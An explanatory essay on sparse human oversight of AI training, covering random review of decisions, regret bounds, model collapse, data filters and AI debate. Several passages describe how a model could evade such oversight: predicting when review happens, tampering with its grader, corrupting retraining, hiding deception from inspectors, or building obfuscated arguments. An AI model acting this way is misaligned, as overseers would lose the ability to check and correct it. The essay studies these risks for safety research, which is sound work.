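The plan works only if people can review every example when it requires them to. If 5% of training examples are flawed, reviewers have to read about 3,400 on average before they see 100 sound ones in a row, which takes 560 hours at ten minutes each. If 10% are flawed, they have to read about 376,000, which would take one person more than 30 working years. A factory can slow the line while inspectors catch up, but a laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to cut the review short, and then neither limit would hold. It would be more sensible to discard the batch and fix the generation that wrote it.

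Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection after one defect the plan's weakest point, because the constant switching disrupts the organisation. In a later version, CSP-2, inspectors return to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This version tolerates an isolated mistake but gives less protection against a sudden drop in quality. A laboratory checking AI output could perhaps apply the strict rule to serious flaws and the lenient one to trivial flaws, though someone would have to judge how serious each flaw is.

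Reviewers who miss flaws weaken the plan more than one might expect. With detection probability d, the outgoing rate becomes p(1 − ds), and clean runs also become easier to achieve because some flawed items pass as clean. At d = 0.8, the example plan's outgoing rate is 1.9% when p is 2.5%, only moderately worse than before. But full review now misses one flaw in five, so very bad production leads to a high outgoing rate: 4% when p is 20% and 10% when p is 50%. The outgoing rate is no longer highest at a middling p, and the earlier limit no longer holds for every p.

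Rodriguez and Jeske (2018), in *Short-Run Contexts and Imperfect Testing for Continuous Sampling Plans*, simulated this problem for the US Navy, whose electronic equipment can be hard to test exhaustively. They compared two plans for batches of 3,200 items, one requiring a clean run of 100 items and the other a run of 30. With a perfect test, the stricter plan roughly doubled the inspection work and halved the outgoing defect rate, from 1.36% to 0.66%. With a test that caught 80% of defects, the outgoing rate rose by 62% to about 1.1% under the stricter plan, and by only 12% to about 1.5% under the other. The stricter plan lost more because it relied more on the test, so doubling the work now removed less than a third of the escaping defects instead of half.

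The same problem affects border inspections. Barnes, Hood and Giannini found in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk* that design rules based on perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk when inspectors can miss contamination. ASTM includes instructions for cases where a second inspector finds a defect that full inspection had passed. A laboratory could add a similar check with little extra work by having someone reread a random part of what the first reviewers approved. This would give some estimate of d, but not for flaws that both readers tend to miss.

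Some flaws are too harmful for a plan that tightens review only after finding one. During light review at f = 5%, the first flawed item has a 95% chance of getting through, even with perfect reviewers. A factory can tolerate the next 18 or so escaping before one is caught, but if the first is a backdoor in a released model, full review resumes too late.

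## Christiano's proposal: a human reviews a random few decisions

In Paul Christiano's proposal, a person's verdict on one decision becomes training data, so it can improve all later decisions, most of which nobody reviews. Under Dodge's rules, by contrast, a check removes at most one defect, and the defects that nobody samples reach the customer.

Christiano describes the idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on his blog about controlling AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, records a recommended $50,000 grant for a project on it when Christiano was a PhD student at Berkeley.

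### Acting on a prediction of what a person would say

A machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment can act alone, wait for a human's instructions, or act while a human watches and steps in when necessary. Christiano adds a fourth arrangement. Each time the system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say and acts on the prediction. It also flips a biased coin, which in his example comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions. A person receives the context and gives a judgment only if the coin lands heads, and may do so long after the event.

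Because humans review only a few decisions, a reviewer can spend hours on a choice the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee many machines. The overseer could even be a large group of people, since the review does not delay the machines' work.

People still have to give some real answers, partly to stay in practice and partly because the system needs examples to learn from. Christiano expects a capable system to need few examples. A person told to "be careful with those boxes", for instance, can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker system needs more examples, though many similar systems can share them.

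If the predictions are very good, the system fails only through rare prediction errors and mistakes that the human overseer would have made too. If they are poorer, it will also make errors that a person in the loop would have caught. Christiano suggests testing this in practice by recording the circumstances of past decisions and comparing how well an AI and a human predict what people conclude after long deliberation.

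### Drawing the sample after the decision

In ordinary machine learning, developers label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it, but the real cases may differ from the examples. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes choosing the examples at random from the system's real decisions, only after the system has made them.

Because the coin is flipped after the decision is made, reviewed decisions can tend to contain fewer flaws than the others only if the system can predict the flip. If it can't, the probability of a flaw, p, is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. A system that performs well on reviewed cases therefore also performs well, on average, on the rest. Christiano thinks most present systems don't need such strict randomisation, but he values having a safeguard that takes few resources and should still work for very powerful systems.

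The method also works for live behaviour, because the reviewed cases are real decisions and the model has no separate test to recognise. The probability of review stays constant, so the system cannot wait for a period of light inspection, as the demon that exploits Dodge's plan does.

Reviewed cases match unreviewed ones only in probability. If 100 decisions in a billion are disastrous and people review one in 100,000, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the 100.

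A later post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the system's answer must stay sealed until the person has given theirs, because the system might otherwise influence the verdict it is supposed to predict. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that a physical computer does the grading, and a capable AI might tamper with it. A model that aims to predict correctly and one that aims for a good recorded score behave identically until they get a chance to tamper, so a reviewer checking random decisions cannot tell them apart beforehand.

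Another commenter worries about several such systems working on related questions, each flipping its own coin. Sealing one system's answer doesn't stop the others' answers from affecting events, and the systems could learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them. Using the same coin flips for all the systems would help. A laboratory with thousands of agents would have to consider this problem.

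### Low stakes and the √T bound

Good average behaviour is enough only if no small number of decisions matters much. In 2021 Christiano called such situations low-stakes, meaning that people care only about the system's average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate Christiano's formal version of the proposal in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, and k the number of decisions made before retraining takes account of new data. The target is to lose at most a constant multiple of ρk√T over T decisions, compared with an aligned system.

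Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows, although the total loss keeps growing. If k is 100, the total is of order 100,000ρ after a million decisions, or 0.1ρ per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is of order 1,000,000ρ, or 0.01ρ per decision.

The simplest case, in which the system learns from each decision before making the next, shows why such a target might be achievable. Let V(t) be the expected value of the outcome if the actual system makes the first t decisions and an aligned one makes the rest. V(0) is the value with an aligned system throughout, and V(T) is the value people actually get. The total loss, V(0) − V(T), is the sum of the steps V(t − 1) − V(t). Each step is the value lost through a single decision, and it is at most ρ. If training could measure these losses, reducing them one by one would reduce the total.

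The rest of the argument comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn as they go. In gradient descent, the usual method of training, each update moves the model's parameters a small step downhill on the loss. Let η be the step size, D the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G the steepest slope. The standard proof limits the total excess loss to

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

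The first term is large if the steps are too small, because learning is slow, and the second is large if the steps are so big that each update overreacts to the latest case. The best step size makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then DG√T.

This proof requires a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, so that the slope at any point bounds how much worse that point is than the best one. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and gradient descent may end in one that isn't the lowest.

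Christiano acknowledges the gap but replies that poor optimisation would handicap aligned and unaligned models alike, and that anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why training finds an aligned model almost as easily as an unaligned one. That seems reasonable, but it leaves the √T rate as an unproven hope for neural networks. The argument also depends on people being able to measure the harm from each decision, which may take years to appear.

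The delay matters a lot when many agents work in parallel. If they make k = 1 million decisions before retraining catches up, ρk√T is larger than ρT, the worst possible loss, until T exceeds k², or a trillion decisions. Part of the problem is that the target bound is looser than necessary. If k convex learners took turns, each would have its feedback before its next turn, and their combined loss would be of order ρ√(kT), which is well below ρT once T is well above k.

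Christiano also points out that even when stakes are low, AI could do enormous damage in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. Drift along a chain could take this form, and retraining corrects it only if human reviewers identify it in their feedback.

### How many reviews a given accuracy takes

The √T bound assumes feedback on every decision. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) covers forecasters that can ask for the right answer only a limited number of times. It proves upper and lower bounds on the best possible error that match up to a constant factor. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives the formula and a short proof.

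The forecaster has N candidate predictors and faces n decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. For each decision, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with a higher weight. It then receives the right answer with probability ε = m/n, so it receives about m answers in total. Whenever it receives an answer, it lowers the weight of the candidates that did badly, based on their loss divided by ε. Dividing by ε makes up for the missing answers, so the estimated losses are correct on average.

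The proof shows that the expected excess loss over the best single candidate is at most nη/(2ε) + ln N/η, where η now controls how sharply the weights react. Choosing η to make the two terms equal gives a total of n√(2 ln N/m). Per decision, that is

√(2 ln N / m).

This bound does not depend on the total number of decisions. With Christiano's coin, a billion decisions produce about 10,000 reviews. For a million candidates, 2 ln N is 27.6, so the average excess error is at most √(27.6/10,000), or 5.3 percentage points. If the same 10,000 reviews were spread at random over a trillion decisions, the bound would be the same.

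| Human reviews | Expected excess error, 1,000 candidates | Expected excess error, a million candidates | Limit at 95% confidence, a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 points | 17 points | none |
| 10,000 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 33 points |
| 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 3.3 points |

The last column comes from a second theorem, which bounds the loss in a single run instead of the average over many runs. This bound is much weaker, so the forecaster would need about 436,000 reviews to be 95% sure of staying within five points.

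Both theorems hold even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing all earlier decisions and coin flips, as long as the next flip stays secret. But they guarantee only average performance, so an excess error rate of 5.3 percentage points over a billion decisions means 53 million additional errors. If the number of reviews stays fixed, these errors grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

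No other method can do much better in general. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider a sequence of yes-or-no cases in which one answer is right slightly more often than the other. If that answer is right 50.25% of the time, any forecaster has at least a 28% chance of misidentifying it after 10,000 reviews.

The larger obstacle to using the formula for AI is the size of N, the number of candidates. The formula works for a laboratory choosing among a thousand versions of a model. But if every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, ln N is about 11 billion, and a limit of five points requires nearly nine trillion reviews. Real networks learn from far fewer examples than that. The theorem doesn't account for this, so a laboratory can't use it to certify them.

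If one candidate never errs, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven give a method that chooses which answers to ask for, instead of asking for each with a fixed probability. In easy cases it needs only about √n answers, but in the worst case it needs a number proportional to n to achieve the best possible error.

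Acting on the human's answer, as well as learning from it, reduces errors further. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, give the example of a platform that can send a limited number of posts to human moderators and then follows their verdict. Leaving out constants, about 32,000 reviews among a million posts reduce the total excess loss to the order of 1,000, compared with about 5,600 if the platform only learns from the reviews. Part of the gain comes from the reviewed posts, where the moderators do better than any fixed rule could.

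### Irreversible harm, damaged retraining and wrong verdicts

If one decision in a thousand causes an irreversible disaster, a million decisions cause a thousand disasters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore want the total risk to approach zero, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average loss to do so. In their model, each decision carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent can ask a human mentor what to do. They prove that if the agent asks about a shrinking share of decisions, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

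They also give conditions under which sparse questions are enough. The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, and advice about one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. Under these conditions, the added risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions that need a question both approach zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which continues this work, the agent acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and otherwise asks first.

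That is very different from Christiano's random review, because the human answers before the action and the agent chooses when to ask. The condition about similar situations also fails for the coding agent with the ambiguous alias, which faces two situations that look identical but call for different actions. A system that conceals its aims could choose not to ask.

A decision that damages the retraining process also breaks the bound, even if it does little direct harm, because corrections stop arriving and the delay k then has no limit. Christiano's definition rules this out by assuming that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control from people. This assumption is demanding in a bootstrapping chain, because each generation's ordinary decisions include writing training data and grading answers.

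Buhl and colleagues try to design a setup where the assumption could hold. One copy of a model advises researchers but can't run code. Another does research in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a scientific paper before the developers reset the data centre. Training continues during deployment to keep the error rate from drifting past a fixed limit, with debates between AI systems to assist the human judge.

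They call it plausible that this setting is low-stakes, but don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Among other things, developers would need evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn reward in order to keep training from reinforcing them. The reset removes whatever the agent left behind in the data centre, but not a false result that researchers have already used to build the next generation.

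The bounds also measure error against the human's verdicts, so they are only as reliable as those verdicts. More reviews can compensate for random mistakes. If reviewers give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, regardless of the case, a real difference between two candidates appears only 60% as large, and the laboratory needs about 2.8 times as many reviews to detect it. But if reviewers always approve a certain kind of flaw, more reviews make the problem worse, because the system learns more precisely what they approve. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from their setting, and they expect less systematic human bias in the remaining technical questions.

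### Inspecting the model instead of its decisions

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of oversight that doesn't depend on a bad decision turning up in a sample. It starts from amplification, another of Christiano's ideas. A person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. The improved model then helps the person in the next round.

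In "intermittent oversight", the team also inspects the model whenever the target of its training changes. A person with access to the previous version uses tools to examine the new one's internal workings and tries to provoke it into deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In principle, this could expose a dangerous tendency that appears in only one in a billion decisions, which a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss.

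In this scheme, people check every new version instead of a few decisions, so their workload grows with the number of training rounds, not the number of decisions. Hubinger adds that a model can take the person's place in the team for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. That saves labour but makes the oversight depend more on the model's own judgment.

The scheme has no counterpart to the √T bound, and it depends on the detection probability, which nobody knows for a deceptive model. Hubinger thinks inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, since a model that is already deceptive may start to hide the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the team the model learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than that team by finding more efficient ways to do the same work. Even a stronger overseer could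 miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger suggests checking instead for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as choosing answers without regard to their later consequences.

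## Training on model output with a small share of human data

People can also limit drift by contributing training data instead of checking outputs. In the experiments below, each generation of a model trains mostly on text or images that its predecessor produced, and the rest of its training data comes from people. This human data pulls the next model back towards what people originally made, but it doesn't remove bad outputs from the training set. Drift is measured most directly in these chains because researchers can run dozens of generations of a small model and compare each one with the same human test set.

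Training without human data usually leads to model collapse, in which quality or variety declines with each generation until the models are of little use. Rare things tend to disappear first. If each generation writes a new corpus by drawing words at the frequencies in the last one, a word's count rises and falls by chance, but once it reaches zero the word can't come back. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. A word that occurs ten times has a 50% chance of disappearing within 27 generations, and one that occurs 100 times has the same chance within about 285. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its original count.

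### The early experiments

The best-known demonstration is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and its own output. In one version they kept none of the original text and trained for five epochs (passes through the data) per generation, and in the other they kept 10% and trained for ten. They ran each version five times and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word of real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

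Perplexity was lower (better) in the version with 10% original text. But Li and colleagues point out that the two versions also differ in training length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the human data.

In a 2023 preprint, Alemohammad and colleagues compared training on synthetic data alone, on synthetic data added to a fixed human dataset, and on synthetic data mixed with new human data in every generation. They found that quality or variety declines unless each generation receives enough fresh human data.

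A more recent experiment had more encouraging results for small shares of real data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes repeatedly fine-tuning a GPT model with 125 million parameters on a larger collection of Wikipedia text. Without real data, the variety of the model's output fell nearly to zero and its perplexity on unseen text got steadily worse. With 10% real data in each round, the output kept most of its variety, perplexity continued to improve, and the model still produced reasonable text after 50 rounds.

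### Why the shift levels off at 1/α

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, offer an explanation of why a constant share of human data, α, can be enough to limit drift. Each generation trains on a mixture in which a share α is original human data and the remaining 1 − α is its predecessor's output. The human data has not shifted. The predecessor's output carries the shift already in the mixture the predecessor trained on, plus any error the predecessor added when it learned and reproduced that mixture.

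Let S(i) be the accumulated shift after i generations, and e the most that one generation can add. Then

S(i) ≤ (1 − α) × (S(i − 1) + e).

Starting from zero, adding up the terms and rounding up slightly gives

S(i) ≤ e × (1 − (1 − α)^i) / α.

As i grows, (1 − α)^i approaches zero and the bound levels off at e/α. With 10% human data, the accumulated shift can never exceed ten times the one-generation shift, and with 1% it can never exceed a hundred times. These are the bounds as multiples of e:

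| Human share α | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 19.8 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 18.2 | 63 | 100 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In a chain of 20 generations, 1% human data hardly improves on none. Its benefit appears only in longer chains.

The limit has the same form as average drift under random audits when the growth factor is 1, with α in place of the effective check rate. But random audits leave some long runs of generations unchecked, while human data limits drift in every generation.

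Steady deterioration without human data is a real effect, not just a weakness of the proof. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on it for normally distributed data. With 10,000 examples per generation and 100 effective dimensions, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least 1% after 20 generations and at least 63% after 200, where 100% means no overlap. According to the paper, keeping even 1% real data changes this behavior qualitatively, which is consistent with the finite limit in the table.

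### What the bound requires

The theorem assumes that:

- every generation reuses the same original human data, at share α;
- the loss on a single example has an upper limit, M;
- the training method is stable, so that changing one training example hardly changes the resulting model;
- the generator is "recursively stable", so that changing one original example hardly changes its output even after i generations;
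- each generation adds a shift of about the same size.

The human data is reused, so people have to produce it only once as long as the training set stays the same size. A training set ten times larger needs ten times as much human data to keep α constant.

The shift is measured in average loss, so this is an average-case guarantee. If losses range from 0 to M, one generation can add at most 2Mδ to the shift, where δ is the total variation distance between its training distribution and its output distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs). After many generations, the shift is at most 2Mδ/α, where α is the share of human data. Average losses can never differ by more than M, so this bound is informative only if δ is less than α/2. With 1% human data, each generation would have to reproduce its training distribution to within 0.5%.

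That condition is hard to meet. For diffusion models, a common type of image generator, Fu and colleagues cite a result in which δ shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data. Reducing the human share from 10% to 1% while keeping the same guarantee would take 10,000 times as much training data.

Recursive stability may be even harder to secure. Fu and colleagues prove it for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but only when the model predicts answers from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In their bound, a small change in the original data can grow with every layer and every generation, and the human share has to be large enough to cancel that growth. In a long chain, α has to be about

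1 − b^(−L), with b = (1 + 2B)e^(2B),

where L is the number of layers and B limits the size of the attention weights. For six layers and B = 0.1, this is 90%. For B = 1, all but about one part in 100 million of the data would have to be human. Fu and colleagues correctly call this a constant share, but it isn't a small one. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so real transformers may well be stable with much less human data. The theorem just doesn't show that they are.

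### Keeping all earlier data

In the setup so far, each generation discards its predecessor's training data except for the human part. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) studied what happens if developers keep all of it. The first model trains on T human examples. Each later model trains on those plus T examples generated by each earlier model, so by the hundredth generation only 1% of the data is human.

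They prove that in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the error stays bounded all the same. Let E₁ be the expected squared error of the first model. With v input variables and noise of variance σ², it equals σ²v/(T − v − 1). If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total after n generations is n × E₁. If the data accumulates, generation i's new examples make up only 1/i of the training set. Their noise therefore moves the fitted line only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error:

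error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The benefit doesn't come from the larger training set alone. If developers let the training set grow at the same rate but fill it entirely with the latest model's output, generation i adds 1/i instead of 1/i², and the error grows slowly without limit. As multiples of E₁, the errors are:

| Generations | Data replaced, same size | Data replaced, growing size | All data kept |
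|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The share of human data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely, as long as developers also keep the output of the early generations in the training data, because it is still close to the human data. But the hundredth generation then trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models can still deteriorate if developers train on a fixed-size subset to save computing time.

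Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose for every model size and setting when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment used no human data. It shows that keeping the original data holds a chain near wherever it started.

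With images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

Synthetic data may also make a model worse even if error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than a model trained on the real data alone. Fu and colleagues' error bound for transformers trained on accumulated data contains the factorial of the number of generations, which is 3.6 million for ten generations, so it doesn't show that error stays bounded in long chains.

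### How 1% of synthetic data can cause a lasting error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict all this. They claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse. They also study linear regression, but the synthetic data comes from a source that is wrong by a fixed amount. If c² is the size of this mismatch and n the total number of examples, then with plenty of data the test error is approximately

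σ²v/n + (1 − α)² × c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01² × c², or one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. With 90% synthetic data, it is 81% of the mismatch. The "collapse" at 1% is therefore a very low floor under the error. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 input variables, the first term takes a million examples to fall to that floor.

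The two results differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the number of new examples per generation and increase the number of generations. Their models make only random errors, which would shrink if each generation produced more data. Dohmatob and colleagues increase the amount of data but keep the mismatch fixed, so more data never removes it.

The studies also define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) draws on a survey that found eight definitions, including any increase in error, a change in how performance improves with more data, and the loss of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse if it means error that grows without limit, but their face models still lost rare details.

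*Strong Model Collapse* itself contains a result that brings the two views together. Suppose developers retrain the generator in each round on a mixture with a constant human share. The original mismatch then fades, and the squared error settles at

E / (1 − (1 − α)²),

where E is the error that the same amount of data would produce without any mismatch. For α = 10% this is 5.3 times E, and for α = 1% it is about 50 times. Taking square roots to compare distances, the model ends up about 2.3 or 7 times as far from the truth. Fu and colleagues' limits of 10 and 100 are much larger because they allow every generation to err in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out. Drift in an AI chain could easily resemble the worse case, for example if training rewards the same kind of flattery in every generation.

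Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that this approach is practical. In their experiments with half human data, five rounds of mixing gave worse results than training on the human half alone. Developers would also need to know which data is human, and Fu and colleagues note that synthetic content is hard to detect reliably. If models wrote half of the text that a laboratory counts as human, an α that the laboratory believes is 10% is actually 5%, and the limit on accumulated shift doubles.

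### When a filter selects the training data

Developers can also filter synthetic data before training on it. This is closer to checking, because the filter rejects bad examples, but it has to judge every one. People can do this sparsely only if they train an AI filter on a smaller number of human examples.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied imperfect filters in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their regression model, the filter accepts any example close enough to its own estimate of the truth, which they call its "knowledge center". The filter's bias is the distance between this estimate and the truth.

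Suppose the right answer is 1, the filter's estimate is 0, and the filter accepts anything between −2 and 2. A perfect model produces answers that scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The filter rejects about 16% of them, almost all because they are above 2, so the average accepted answer is only 0.72. If each later model's answers scatter just as widely around the previous average, the next two averages are 0.53 and 0.40. The loop moves steadily towards the filter's estimate of 0, even though the filter always accepts the correct answer.

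Yi and colleagues prove this more generally. In each round, the model's distance from the filter's estimate shrinks by at least a constant factor, apart from random noise that depends on the number of accepted examples. The loop is therefore stable even with a biased filter. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to the filter's estimate. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

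In the long run, filtering helps only if the filter is closer to the truth than the original model was. With a filter bias of 1, a model that starts at a distance of 3 from the truth improves, while one that starts at 0.5 gets worse. A model may also improve at first and get worse later, because filtering removes random error quickly while the filter's bias builds up more slowly. A laboratory that watched only the first few rounds could easily miss the later decline.

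The experiments fit this account. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a filter rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. But the filter had been trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. With filters trained on fewer images, improvement stopped early or reversed.

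They also retrained a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news articles. The filter kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that best matched human-written ones. Performance improved over the first few of 15 rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, it only fluctuated. The filter needed a human summary for every article, so human input was not sparse here either.

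The theorem also assumes that the filter stays the same. In a bootstrapping chain, each generation may supply the filter for the next. If so, the target moves with the models, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays near the truth. Using one filter, trained on human judgments, for the whole chain would keep the target fixed, although the filter's fixed bias might matter more as the models improve.

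### From perplexity to values and honesty

These experiments measured properties such as perplexity, variety, image quality and overlap with reference summaries, but none measured honesty. A model can predict human text very well and still mislead its users, because human text contains many lies. The self-distillation experiments described earlier showed that good scores on other tests don't rule out a change in values.

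Training on human data moves a model back towards that data, which may not match what the model's principals want. If a tenth of the training data were ordinary human writing, it would probably preserve vocabulary and style. But ordinary writing contains little about how an AI system should report its own mistakes or treat an instruction to stop, so limiting drift in these behaviours would require including examples of the intended behaviour in the human share.

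A small share of human data can miss rare situations entirely. Suppose a training set has a million examples, 10% of them human, and a certain kind of temptation to deceive occurs in one example in 100,000. The human part then contains one relevant example on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none and so offers no direct guidance on that temptation. Average measures would hardly change as a result. If a model started to deceive people in one output in 10,000, the total variation distance would change by only about 0.0001.

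The results on filters probably carry over better, at least in direction. If people or AI judges prefer confident answers to honest admissions of doubt, repeated selection should make models more confident, whether or not they are right. Yi and colleagues mention related theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues, in which repeatedly selecting the outputs people prefer drives a model towards the highest-rated outputs and removes variety. Estimating the rate of this drift reliably would require testing each generation's honesty against answers people have checked independently of the filter.

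## Debate and interactive proofs: checking a few steps of a long argument

People can test a model's honesty only on answers they can judge, and they may be unable to judge a long piece of work. A reviewer could need days to check a safety assessment with 200 linked steps or a change to thousands of lines of code. Debate is a way to reach a verdict on the whole work by having a person judge one small part of it.

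Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI, usually called Alice, makes a claim and breaks it into sub-claims. A second AI, Bob, challenges one sub-claim as false. Alice breaks that one down, and they continue until the disputed sub-claim is small enough for a person to judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes the step that calls a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. The judge can look up which version is installed without reading the rest of the code.

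### Counting human judgments

The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Researchers count how often a protocol consults the oracle, because each answer takes a person's time. They also treat its answers as correct by definition.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a few answers from the judge can be enough to check a long argument. Suppose Alice writes out an argument with a million steps. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by redoing the work, and if there is none, whichever step he names will turn out to be right. In another version, Alice gives only her result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds only one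 of the million steps is left to check.

The number of human judgments per debate stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the debaters' work is feasible and the judge's is far smaller. If human answers are consistent and correct, the honest side is guaranteed to win even in the worst case.

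Even at one judgment per debate, grading 100,000 training examples takes 100,000 human judgments, unless people judge only a random sample of the debates, chosen with Christiano's coin. The scheme uses human judges only during training. Once the system is in use, people rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The number of human answers needed rises steeply if people disagree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure. Small errors in such figures can add up over a long argument. Let K be the most by which the argument can magnify them, so if every probability is off by one percentage point, the final one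 is off by at most K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K².

For K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because Alice's figure has to be right to within a fraction of a percentage point. This number is constant however long the argument is, but no laboratory could collect that many answers. The protocol's constants suit the proof, and much smaller ones would probably work.

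Judges need to read very little if both debaters are all-powerful. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation with m logical operations, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. Most of these bits only identify the operation that Bob disputes. Real debaters have limited abilities, which leads to the next problem.

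### When neither side can find the false step

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest Alice breaks an easy question into sub-claims that are very hard to settle. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong, and therefore that some sub-claim is false, without being able to tell which one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

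Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the full argument, down to steps that people could judge. In the programming example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. That gives up much of the appeal of debate, in which the two sides develop only the part they dispute.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

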